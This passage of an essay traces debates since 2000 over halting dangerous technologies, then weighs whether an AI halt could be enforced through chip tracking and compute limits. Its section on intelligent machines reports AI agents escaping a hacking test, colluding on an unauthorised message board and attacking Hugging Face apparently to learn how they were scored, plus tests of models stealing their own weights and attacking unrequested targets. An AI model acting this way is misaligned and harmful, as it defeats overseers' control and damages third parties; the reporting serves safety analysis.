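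Yudkowsky once warned that a halt would leave AI to rogue states. That warning had more force when he thought a careful builder might succeed where a careless one would kill everyone. In September 2025, he and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even a careful laboratory using modern methods would fail. If they are right, the world loses little by letting careful laboratories fall behind. A failed halt could still do harm by making a later solution harder to find or share.

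In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said the institute's objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

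### What Yudkowsky and Soares still believe

Neither man has come to oppose technology in general. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book, they complain that the United States regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power far too heavily, and question why hair stylists need a licence. To people who fear that a ban on advanced AI would slow progress, they recommend speeding up something else, such as nuclear power or research into making people healthier. They are still trying to choose which technologies come first, much as Bostrom suggested, but they now want to stop advanced AI instead of speeding it up.

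They also want a narrower ban than the one Yudkowsky attacked in 2001. People could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and researchers could continue work on medical AI under supervision if they avoided "dangerous generality".

The supplement cites the regulation of hairdressing, drugs and nuclear fuel as proof that humanity can slow a technology down. Most of these examples involve one country regulating its own citizens, and nuclear fuel is a rare case in which international controls have worked fairly well. None of them resolves Yudkowsky's earlier objection to the word "we", that humanity does not act as a single agent.

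Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the real obstacle is ignorance, and that people who say nobody can stop the race have not understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's 2001 position than it may seem, because a country doesn't need to be altruistic to avoid its own destruction. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and then continued to build it. They accepted that disaster was possible, but not that it was close to certain. Yudkowsky and Soares need to persuade people of the stronger claim, which experts dispute.

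### The view that careful people should keep building

Many safety researchers still hold something like Yudkowsky's earlier view. Katja Grace wanted her colleagues to take a slowdown seriously, and she listed the objections they gave her in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Some thought it futile, because a delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years. Others thought it absurdly ambitious to try to convince even AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. A third group thought faster work now might be safer, either because progress would then be smoother or because safety research is probably most useful just before somebody builds the dangerous system.

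The smoothness argument derives from Yudkowsky's point about computing power. If research stops while chips keep improving, the first developer to resume can make a sudden jump, and people will have less time to react at each stage. This is a reason not to halt software alone, but it has little force against a halt that also limits chips.

The argument about timing matters more for people who work in AI laboratories. Some problems appear only in capable systems, so a researcher without access to one may spend years on the wrong question, as Yudkowsky's institute arguably did. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 reasoned that powerful AI was probably coming anyway and that people who cared about safety should be among those building it. These people would learn from the most advanced systems and could show competitors that precautions were practical.

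This position has an advantage over the institute's original plan because it doesn't require anyone to solve the whole problem in theory before building anything. A weaker system can misbehave without killing everyone, and its developers can study what went wrong. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that trial and error is useless against extinction. The two claims are compatible as long as the lessons from weaker systems still apply to the first one that could escape control, but nobody knows whether they will.

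Careful builders also add to the competition they worry about. A laboratory has to stay near the front to study the most advanced systems, and every time it catches up, its rivals have a reason to hurry. So the case for building carefully depends on whether a laboratory at the front learns enough to make up for the time everyone loses because of the added competition.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that governments build an "off switch", the ability to monitor frontier AI development and stop it if necessary, before they agree on whether to use it. Some careful builders could accept this first step. People who expect safe AI to succeed can support it as insurance, for instance against terrorism, while those who expect it to fail can support it as preparation for a halt.

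## Were the dangers real, and were they near?

Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to do, but they all expected dangerous machines. Many people who worked with computers in 2000 did not expect them. In September of that year, Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected Joy's proposal in *Not By Reason Alone*, published in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that chips were getting faster but that this would not make them smarter, just as moving your arms faster won't make you brighter. He saw nothing in current research that would lead to intelligent machines.

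Dertouzos also thought nobody can tell where a technology is going. Engineers developed time-sharing in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Arpanet to save money on contractors' computers. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. He wanted AI research to continue until there were grounds beyond imagination for fearing it, and people to stay ready to stop once a danger was imminent.

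This argument also works against him, because if nobody can foresee what a technology will do, nobody can be confident that it is safe. Waiting for evidence is sensible when there will be some warning and people can repair the first damage, but Joy was worried about cases where the damage would come without warning and people could not repair it.

### Straight lines and curves

Kurzweil agreed with Dertouzos that relinquishment was wrong but thought Dertouzos's scepticism shortsighted. In their exchange, which the magazine printed as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, they first disagreed about whether machines were already getting smarter. Kurzweil had recently talked with a German speaker through a translation program, which would have been impossible a few years earlier. He added that a machine need not match a person to be dangerous, since computer viruses copy themselves and do damage without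 much intelligence. Dertouzos replied that his own laboratory had plenty of programs that understood speech, as long as the speaker kept to a subject such as the weather or airline bookings. But he was more cautious than in his column, saying that nobody had any basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not be achieved.

He was less convincing about misuse. He compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or kill somebody, and argued that the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same because the ratio of good to evil people does. But if one person in ten million would kill as many others as possible, there were 600 such people among the six billion alive in 2000, and they could kill far more people with engineered viruses than with axes.

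Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted the forecasts about hardware but not the ones about software. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, complained that programs break rather than adapt and seem to get slower as chips get faster. Ten years earlier his laptop had needed an hour to index its files, while his new, much faster one needed all night, partly because a program's work often grows faster than the amount of data. He saw no evidence that people could write software capable of designing its own successors. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone employed in keeping the computers running.

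Lanier also noticed that people were already adapting themselves to stupid programs. Americans borrowed money they did not need to improve the ratings that credit software gave them. Kaczynski had expected people to hand decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, but on Lanier's account people would do it even when the machines' decisions were bad.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) called Lanier's attitude "engineer's pessimism", the short-sightedness of people immersed in today's difficulties. He wrote that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. At a constant rate the job would take 10,000 years, but if output doubled every year it would take less than fourteen, because the total after *n* years is 2ⁿ − 1 times the first year's work. He thought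 forecasters who assumed the current pace would continue made the same mistake.

Kurzweil applied this to nanotechnology too. In Partisan Review (2002), he wrote that a Nobel Prize-winning biologist had said self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a pretty good estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only about thirty years.

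Kurzweil's argument was much stronger for computing than for nanotechnology, partly because it relied on measurable progress. Engineers could count operations per second, and geneticists could count the DNA bases they had sequenced, but nobody could plot progress towards a molecular assembler because nobody had built even a crude one. Kurzweil also acknowledged that growth in any one technology eventually levels off, and continues only if another technology takes over.

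### Leaving society out

In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, accused both the optimists and the pessimists of "tunnel vision", by which they meant predicting the future from the technology alone (Brown and Duguid, 2001). In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had promised household uranium plants and cars with a reactor the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100 because of costs, technical problems, protests and the interests of coal and gas producers.

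Brown and Duguid's main recent example was genetically modified food. It had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against it. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops. They quoted a supporter of the industry who had concluded, wrongly, that food biotechnology was dead. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and now plant more than 200 million, though hardly any in Europe. Society had redirected the technology without stopping it. That may be enough for maize, but a dangerous replicator would spread beyond the countries that allowed it.

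George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, was less polite. In 2001 he and Richard Vigilante wrote a reply titled "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" They thought the scenarios were far-fetched and suspected that these scenarios would become an excuse for government control.

Brown and Duguid took self-replication more seriously, but pointed out that nothing replicates on its own. An invasive seaweed was spreading off France and California because conditions there suited it and it had no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts can organise against it. They also recalled the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that population would double every 25 years unless something checked it. Eight doublings in two centuries would have multiplied the world's population by 256, but it had grown about sixfold.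 His error helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor, and they feared that exaggerating the new dangers might similarly lead to the loss of civil liberties.

They hoped society would prove Joy wrong by responding to his warning. This makes their view hard to test, because if no disaster happens, either the danger was small or the warning worked. These two explanations are fairly easy to tell apart for gray goo, since nobody has built the replicators or a defence against them.

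### Gray goo

The fear began with a calculation by Drexler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length. He imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Because each copy would also build copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and reach about 69 billion, whereas the original machine working alone would make only 36 copies. The replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and, at the same rate, outweigh the Earth within two days.

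Drexler knew that his replicator could not keep copying itself indefinitely, because he had put it in a bottle of chemicals that would run out. The danger comes from a replicator that can operate outside the bottle, which is much harder to build. It would have to find its own energy and materials, take apart whatever it finds, and survive weather and bacteria.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the Earth's living matter. The limits included the supply of energy and scarce chemical elements, how fast the machines could spread, and above all heat. He assumed that converting living matter into replicators would take about 100 million joules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat. He calculated that machines working slowly enough to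 warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. The dry matter of all living things weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so consuming it would release about 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months and the whole surface of the Earth, that is nearly 4 watts per square metre, about as much as the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the replicators finished in a week, they would give off more than 300 watts per square metre, more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

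So replicators could not quietly turn the world to dust in a few days. Freitas concluded that a watchful authority could detect them early and respond. The response would have to be ready by then, and he thought that effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had mostly been general, though he had several concerns about the paper. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, another message in the same discussion, argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, the path to nanotechnology might not be safe, because the first weapons to matter would be better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear bombs, long before anyone could "dust the biosphere".

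Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, thought assemblers were impossible. In Scientific American in September 2001, he gave two reasons, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. He also explained that the idea depended on replication, because a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon.

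Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them, and his machine would press a reactive molecule against the right spot. In a longer exchange printed by Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of material that life makes. Drexler said his machines would work more like a factory, without water or enzymes. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as you want, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

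Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. But he was right to ask what chemistry the machines would use, and Drexler had only calculations when he needed experiments. Scientists have since done a little of what Smalley doubted. In 2008 a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to swap single atoms on a surface, taking over an hour to place about a dozen. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a small molecular machine that joined amino acids in a chosen order. The machine took more than a day to add three amino acids, while a ribosome can add three in a fraction of a second.

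In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines, which made the accident Joy feared look even less likely. Small machines in a factory could make parts for larger machines, which would make parts for larger ones still. According to Drexler's estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, about ten such stages would be enough to get from molecules to a car. Output could still grow exponentially, since a factory can build another factory. But a free-living replicator would be harder to make than the factory, and somebody would have to design it on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought arms races and other deliberate misuse deserved more attention than gray goo.

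Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by 2020, and expected single-molecule circuits to become enormously lucrative before 2010. Neither happened. Kurzweil told Dertouzos that nanotechnologists expected self-replication in the 2020s, if not sooner, but with three years of the decade left, nobody appears to be close. The most progress has been in proteins, where Drexler suggested starting. Scientists can now design new proteins that fold as planned, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The physicists who had told Joy not to expect assemblers soon were right, though this doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible.

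### Engineered diseases

Joy's case was stronger in biology, where replicators already exist. The Australian mousepox result, which Bostrom later cited, became public in January 2001, less than a year after Joy's essay. Researchers on a pest-control project had added a single gene to mousepox, which does not infect people, and produced a virus deadly to mice. This is good evidence for Joy's claim that small, sensible steps can have dangerous results, but weaker evidence that those results are unforeseeable, since other scientists soon argued that published research had made the outcome predictable.

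In 2002 American researchers announced that they had made a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Others have since built larger viruses in a similar way. Information can therefore replace a guarded stock of germs, as Joy expected. But all these teams were experts with good laboratories, so their work doesn't confirm that "knowledge alone" is enough. Much of the skill is practical and takes years to learn in the laboratory.

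Real attackers have found biological attacks difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed and it killed people with nerve gas instead. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Nobody is known to have released an engineered plague in the 26 years since Joy's essay. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, which showed how much harm a new virus can do. Scientists still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident.

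AI could change this by supplying the missing expertise. Lanier wrote in 2000 that biotechnology would not be powerful enough for Joy's scenario without cheap software to guide it. He doubted that such software was coming, because biological data sat in incompatible systems and only "sleep-deprived" researchers could move it between them.

Language models are now very good at answering questions about biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) gave expert virologists practical laboratory questions in their own specialities. The experts could use the internet and averaged 22 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. These scores don't show whether AI helps a beginner do laboratory work, and the best test of that had much less alarming results.

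*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks like those involved in working with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence of tasks, which is no real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

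The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but provides little evidence about those of late 2026, which nobody seems to have tested in the same way. Its participants were also beginners, and trained people may gain more. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. So far the evidence supports Joy's fear of engineered disease more than his picture of the attacker as a lone individual.

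### Intelligent machines

The millionfold increase in computing power that Joy expected by 2030 amounts to about twenty doublings, or thirty years at one doubling every eighteen months. A good personal computer in 2000 carried out roughly a billion operations a second, so a machine a million times faster would carry out 10¹⁵. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, reaches about that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. It costs far more than a personal computer, but companies have bought very large numbers of them. The computing power Joy predicted therefore arrived before 2030, although the chips are still made of silicon.

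Dertouzos had attacked his claim that this would produce an intelligent machine. Dertouzos was right that speed is not enough, since the software of 2000 would be no more intelligent on an H100. But he was wrong to think that speed had so little to do with intelligence, because neural networks, programs that learn from examples, improved steadily as researchers gave them more data and computing power. Kurzweil had mentioned neural networks to Lanier as one way to make a system more complex without making it brittle, but he expected the main breakthrough to come from copying the brain region by region, which engineers did not need to do.

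METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes. By May 2026 it had estimated the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

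In 2001 Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, learning, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference the year before, experts had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. AI systems have since far surpassed a five-year-old in language, but robots have improved much less. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but no robot can build another from raw materials, and the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, which Joy called "small", still looks very large.

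Software can copy itself without mines or factories. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models could carry out the stages of replication. A model would have to obtain money and computers, steal its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), install the copy elsewhere and keep it running. The best model of early 2025 succeeded at least sometimes on most kinds of task, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last. By December 2025 the institute reported success rates of about 60 percent on such tests, up from about 5 percent in 2023. It had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, though that judgement predates the strongest models of 2026.

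The most serious incident so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026) investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, but according to its technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

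Brown and Duguid had said that artificial life would be more a metaphor for society than a threat to it until machines could organise themselves, for example by engineering a cartel or reaching an agreement. The agents came uncomfortably close to that. The incident confirms that AI systems can leave a test, attack a real company without being told to and cooperate in doing so, but not that they wanted to survive or gain power. It was also not replication in Joy's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents, and an agent that breaks into a computer must do more to keep running there.

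The break-in was not a complete fluke. The Next Web (September 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for the previous model. This was a harsher test than ordinary use, but the newer and more capable model behaved worse.

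Joy treated runaway software as a milder danger than nanomachines or a robot species. Twenty-five years later, neither of those exists, and the clearest warning has come from software. Dertouzos wanted to wait until the dangers of AI were supported by more than imagination, and there is now evidence of machines acting outside their instructions. Nobody can supply the same kind of evidence for extinction in advance, and estimates of its likelihood still depend on judgement, as they did when Joy quoted Leslie.

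## Could a halt be enforced?

Nearly everyone who rejected relinquishment said nobody could enforce it, but they gave different reasons. Merkle thought other countries would carry on. Reynolds thought inspectors would never find the hidden laboratories. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that a halt to AI would fail if anybody succeeded even once. Critics often treated these points as one, although any of them can be true while the others are false. Countries may refuse a halt that would be easy to police, or they may agree to one that somebody secretly breaks for decades, and the world may survive the breach.

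### Agreement, detection and damage

Countries are unlikely to agree on a halt if the technology is worth a lot to them and a country that stops alone falls behind. Two governments can also reach an agreement more easily than fifty. But a government that expects a technology to kill its own citizens has a reason to give it up whatever its rivals do.

Whether inspectors catch cheats depends mostly on what the forbidden work requires. They can find a plant that uses as much electricity as a town, but they can hardly find a person with a laptop. Cheats are also easier to catch if forbidden work looks different from permitted work, as Joy recognised when he proposed inspections.

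A breach is fatal only if it can do unlimited harm before anyone responds. That would be true of gray goo as Drexler first imagined it, but not of a hidden store of nerve gas. A ban on nerve gas is useful even if inspectors miss some of it, whereas a ban on something that could end humanity has to stop every attempt, or at least delay each one until people have a defence. Delay is easier, because a secret project has fewer people, worse equipment and less published research to copy.

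### What happened to earlier bans

| Case | Value of what people gave up | Who could do it | What outsiders could see | Harm from one breach | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (US renunciation 1969, convention 1972) | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Many states | Very little | Possibly an epidemic | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
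| Chemical weapons (convention 1993) | Low | Any state with a chemical industry | Stockpiles and large plants | Up to thousands of deaths | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria cheated |
| Nuclear weapons (treaty 1968) | High | A few dozen states | Reactors, enrichment plants and tests | A destroyed city, or a nuclear war | Nine countries have them |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974 to 1975) | Moderate, for a few months | A small number of laboratories | Little, but the scientists knew one another | Possibly an outbreak | The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines |
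| Human reproductive cloning | Low | Specialist laboratories | Little before a birth | Harm to a mother and child | No confirmed birth |
| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Low | Nobody yet | Little | Possibly worldwide | Too early to tell |

Biological weapons are the clearest example of why the three claims need separating. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the convention that followed. It then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A defector described the programme to the British in 1989, and Russia's president admitted its existence in 1992. Countries did agree, but nobody proved the Soviet violation for well over a decade, and the breach killed dozens of people rather than everyone.

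Countries spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have let inspectors check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States remains a party to the convention.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017, and Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Detecting a violation therefore does little to enforce a ban unless other countries are willing to act on it.

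Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent for a halt, because most governments that considered building them held back despite their value. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance. Bombs require uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are hard to hide for long. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

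The biologists' pause of 1974 worked without inspectors. The profession was small, its members depended on the same few funders, and they gave up little and expected the pause to end. The taboo on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer, also without a binding worldwide treaty. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so a human clone may well be possible, but few people want one and the risk to the child is high. In the same year the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His case shows that a determined person can break a taboo of this kind without necessarily destroying it.

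The mirror bacteria case is the closest anyone has come to relinquishment as Joy meant it. Living things build their proteins from left-handed molecules, and a mirror bacterium would use the right-handed versions. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for the work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave this up at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed. But the project had hardly any commercial value, and nobody has yet had a real chance to build a mirror bacterium in defiance of the warning.

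None of these cases combines great commercial value, many parties able to build the technology, and the possibility that a breach could kill everyone. Critics of a halt to AI would say that AI has all three, though whether it does depends partly on hardware.

### Technologies nobody remembers

Maas starts from Joy's essay and thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, partly because weapons that were built are much better known than those that weren't. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

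Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper analysis. The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that drops a project for being expensive or useless has not shown much restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were both dangerous and costly. Maas also includes electric cars, which lost to petrol partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but their batteries were also poor. He accepts that motives are hard to separate, but finds a few cases in which treaties, public pressure or worries about risk seem to have decided the matter.

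Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts adds examples of technologies that were held back even though people clearly wanted them. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have all mostly avoided genetically engineering people, without any agreement between them. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Her examples are good evidence that not every profitable technology is inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that delays a vaccine doesn't give its rivals a military advantage.

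Maas himself warns against much optimism about halting AI. Governments found it easier to drop technologies that took years of work to make money, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. AI products can be sold at every stage of development, and they belong to many companies. Public opposition to AI has grown somewhat since he wrote in 2022, as local campaigns against data centres show.

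### When racing stops paying

Grace also questions whether countries developing AI are in an arms race at all. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, for a net gain of nine. Whatever the other does, each player does better by building, so both build and end up one unit poorer than if neither had.

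She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players own. Building alone now has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 if neither builds. But if the rival builds, holding back is worth −10 and building is worth −6, so each player now does best by making the same choice as the other.

Her payoffs depend on the chance of destruction, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 45 percent. Building when the rival also builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than holding back only when *p* is above 90 percent. Both players therefore race when *p* is below 45 percent and hold back when it is above 90 percent. Between those values, each will hold back if confident that the other will.

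The units are arbitrary, so the percentages don't apply to real AI. The middle range is useful because inspectors there only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped, without forcing anyone to stop. The game also shows how much depends on leaders' estimates of the danger. A president who puts it at 5 percent will see an arms race where Yudkowsky sees mutual suicide, and each will be reasoning correctly from his own estimate.

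Grace also argues that if China were the only obstacle to America slowing down, as is commonly feared, China could propose that both slow down and expect America to accept. The same argument works with the countries reversed. But the argument assumes that both governments fear AI more than they fear each other, and that each would believe the other's promise.

### Outlawing AI or limiting its hardware

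The most thorough review of these ideas before the present AI boom was *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered proposals to outlaw it, either permanently or until people had dealt with its dangers, and concluded that relinquishment was not "a viable class of proposals". They knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up permanently, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. They also thought McKibben's modern examples were misleading. People could abandon DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because these had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably has none.

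Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless supported regulation, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, but they found many obstacles to it. No clear line separates AGI from narrower programs, so it would be hard to define what a law covers. Researchers, as well as their governments, would have to believe in the rules, or they would follow the wording and ignore the purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited a suggestion by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a public demonstration that such machines were close, in which case full AGI might arrive before a treaty.

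The software engineer Anthony Berglas had proposed limiting the hardware as well. He expected computers to match the human brain very soon, so he wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy some of the existing ones. He later told the survey's authors that he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. The survey also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who saw more hope in hardware limits. He argued that chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret.

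Berglas gave up on his plan just before it became more practical. It had to cover ordinary computers, which were everywhere. Companies now train the systems that worry people most on very large clusters of specialised chips.

### Counting chips

Joy assumed that a dangerous technology would require knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. So far, this has been wrong for the most advanced AI. Developers train a language model by adjusting its billions of weights as it processes an enormous amount of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so it needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

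Meta used about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for this. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip in practice, the job takes about ten weeks. The chips, with their servers and cooling, draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for a small town, and the largest data centres now draw many times that. Power companies know where the electricity goes, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment.

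The supply of chips is even easier to watch. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to print them. Governments could require manufacturers to register every chip and report every sale. That would resemble tracking uranium much more closely than Joy expected.

Inspectors would also have to learn what a registered data centre was using its chips for, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and that the company keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the record, and repeat short stretches of training to check that the record was accurate.

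Inspectors would need to check only a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, of missing all 1,000. But this works only if the inspectors know about the data centre and the company cannot tamper with the chips. No government appears to have tried the whole scheme.

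Companies and governments would worry that inspectors would expose their secrets, which was one of America's reasons for rejecting biological inspections in 2001. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that machines do the inspecting. A program could have unlimited access to a country's laboratories but be able to report only treaty violations. Both sides would first have to trust the program, which would be difficult for countries whose distrust of AI led them to negotiate.

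Some governments have used computing power as a legal threshold. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither rule stopped anyone from training a model, but both show that officials can write a limit on computing into law, which nobody managed to do for "certain kinds of knowledge".

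### How a computing limit wears away

A limit on computing becomes weaker as programmers find ways to get the same performance from less of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a developer would need a twentyfold improvement in efficiency to train an equally capable model. At Epoch's rate, that would take a little over four halvings, or about three years.

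In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model comparable with the leading American ones on 2,048 chips in under two months. A cluster of that size could share a building with other computers, and a satellite would be unlikely to reveal it. DeepSeek also published the model's weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, inspectors cannot recover every copy, and people who have one can run or modify it with far fewer chips than its developer needed. A halt could therefore prevent stronger models but could not remove those already published.

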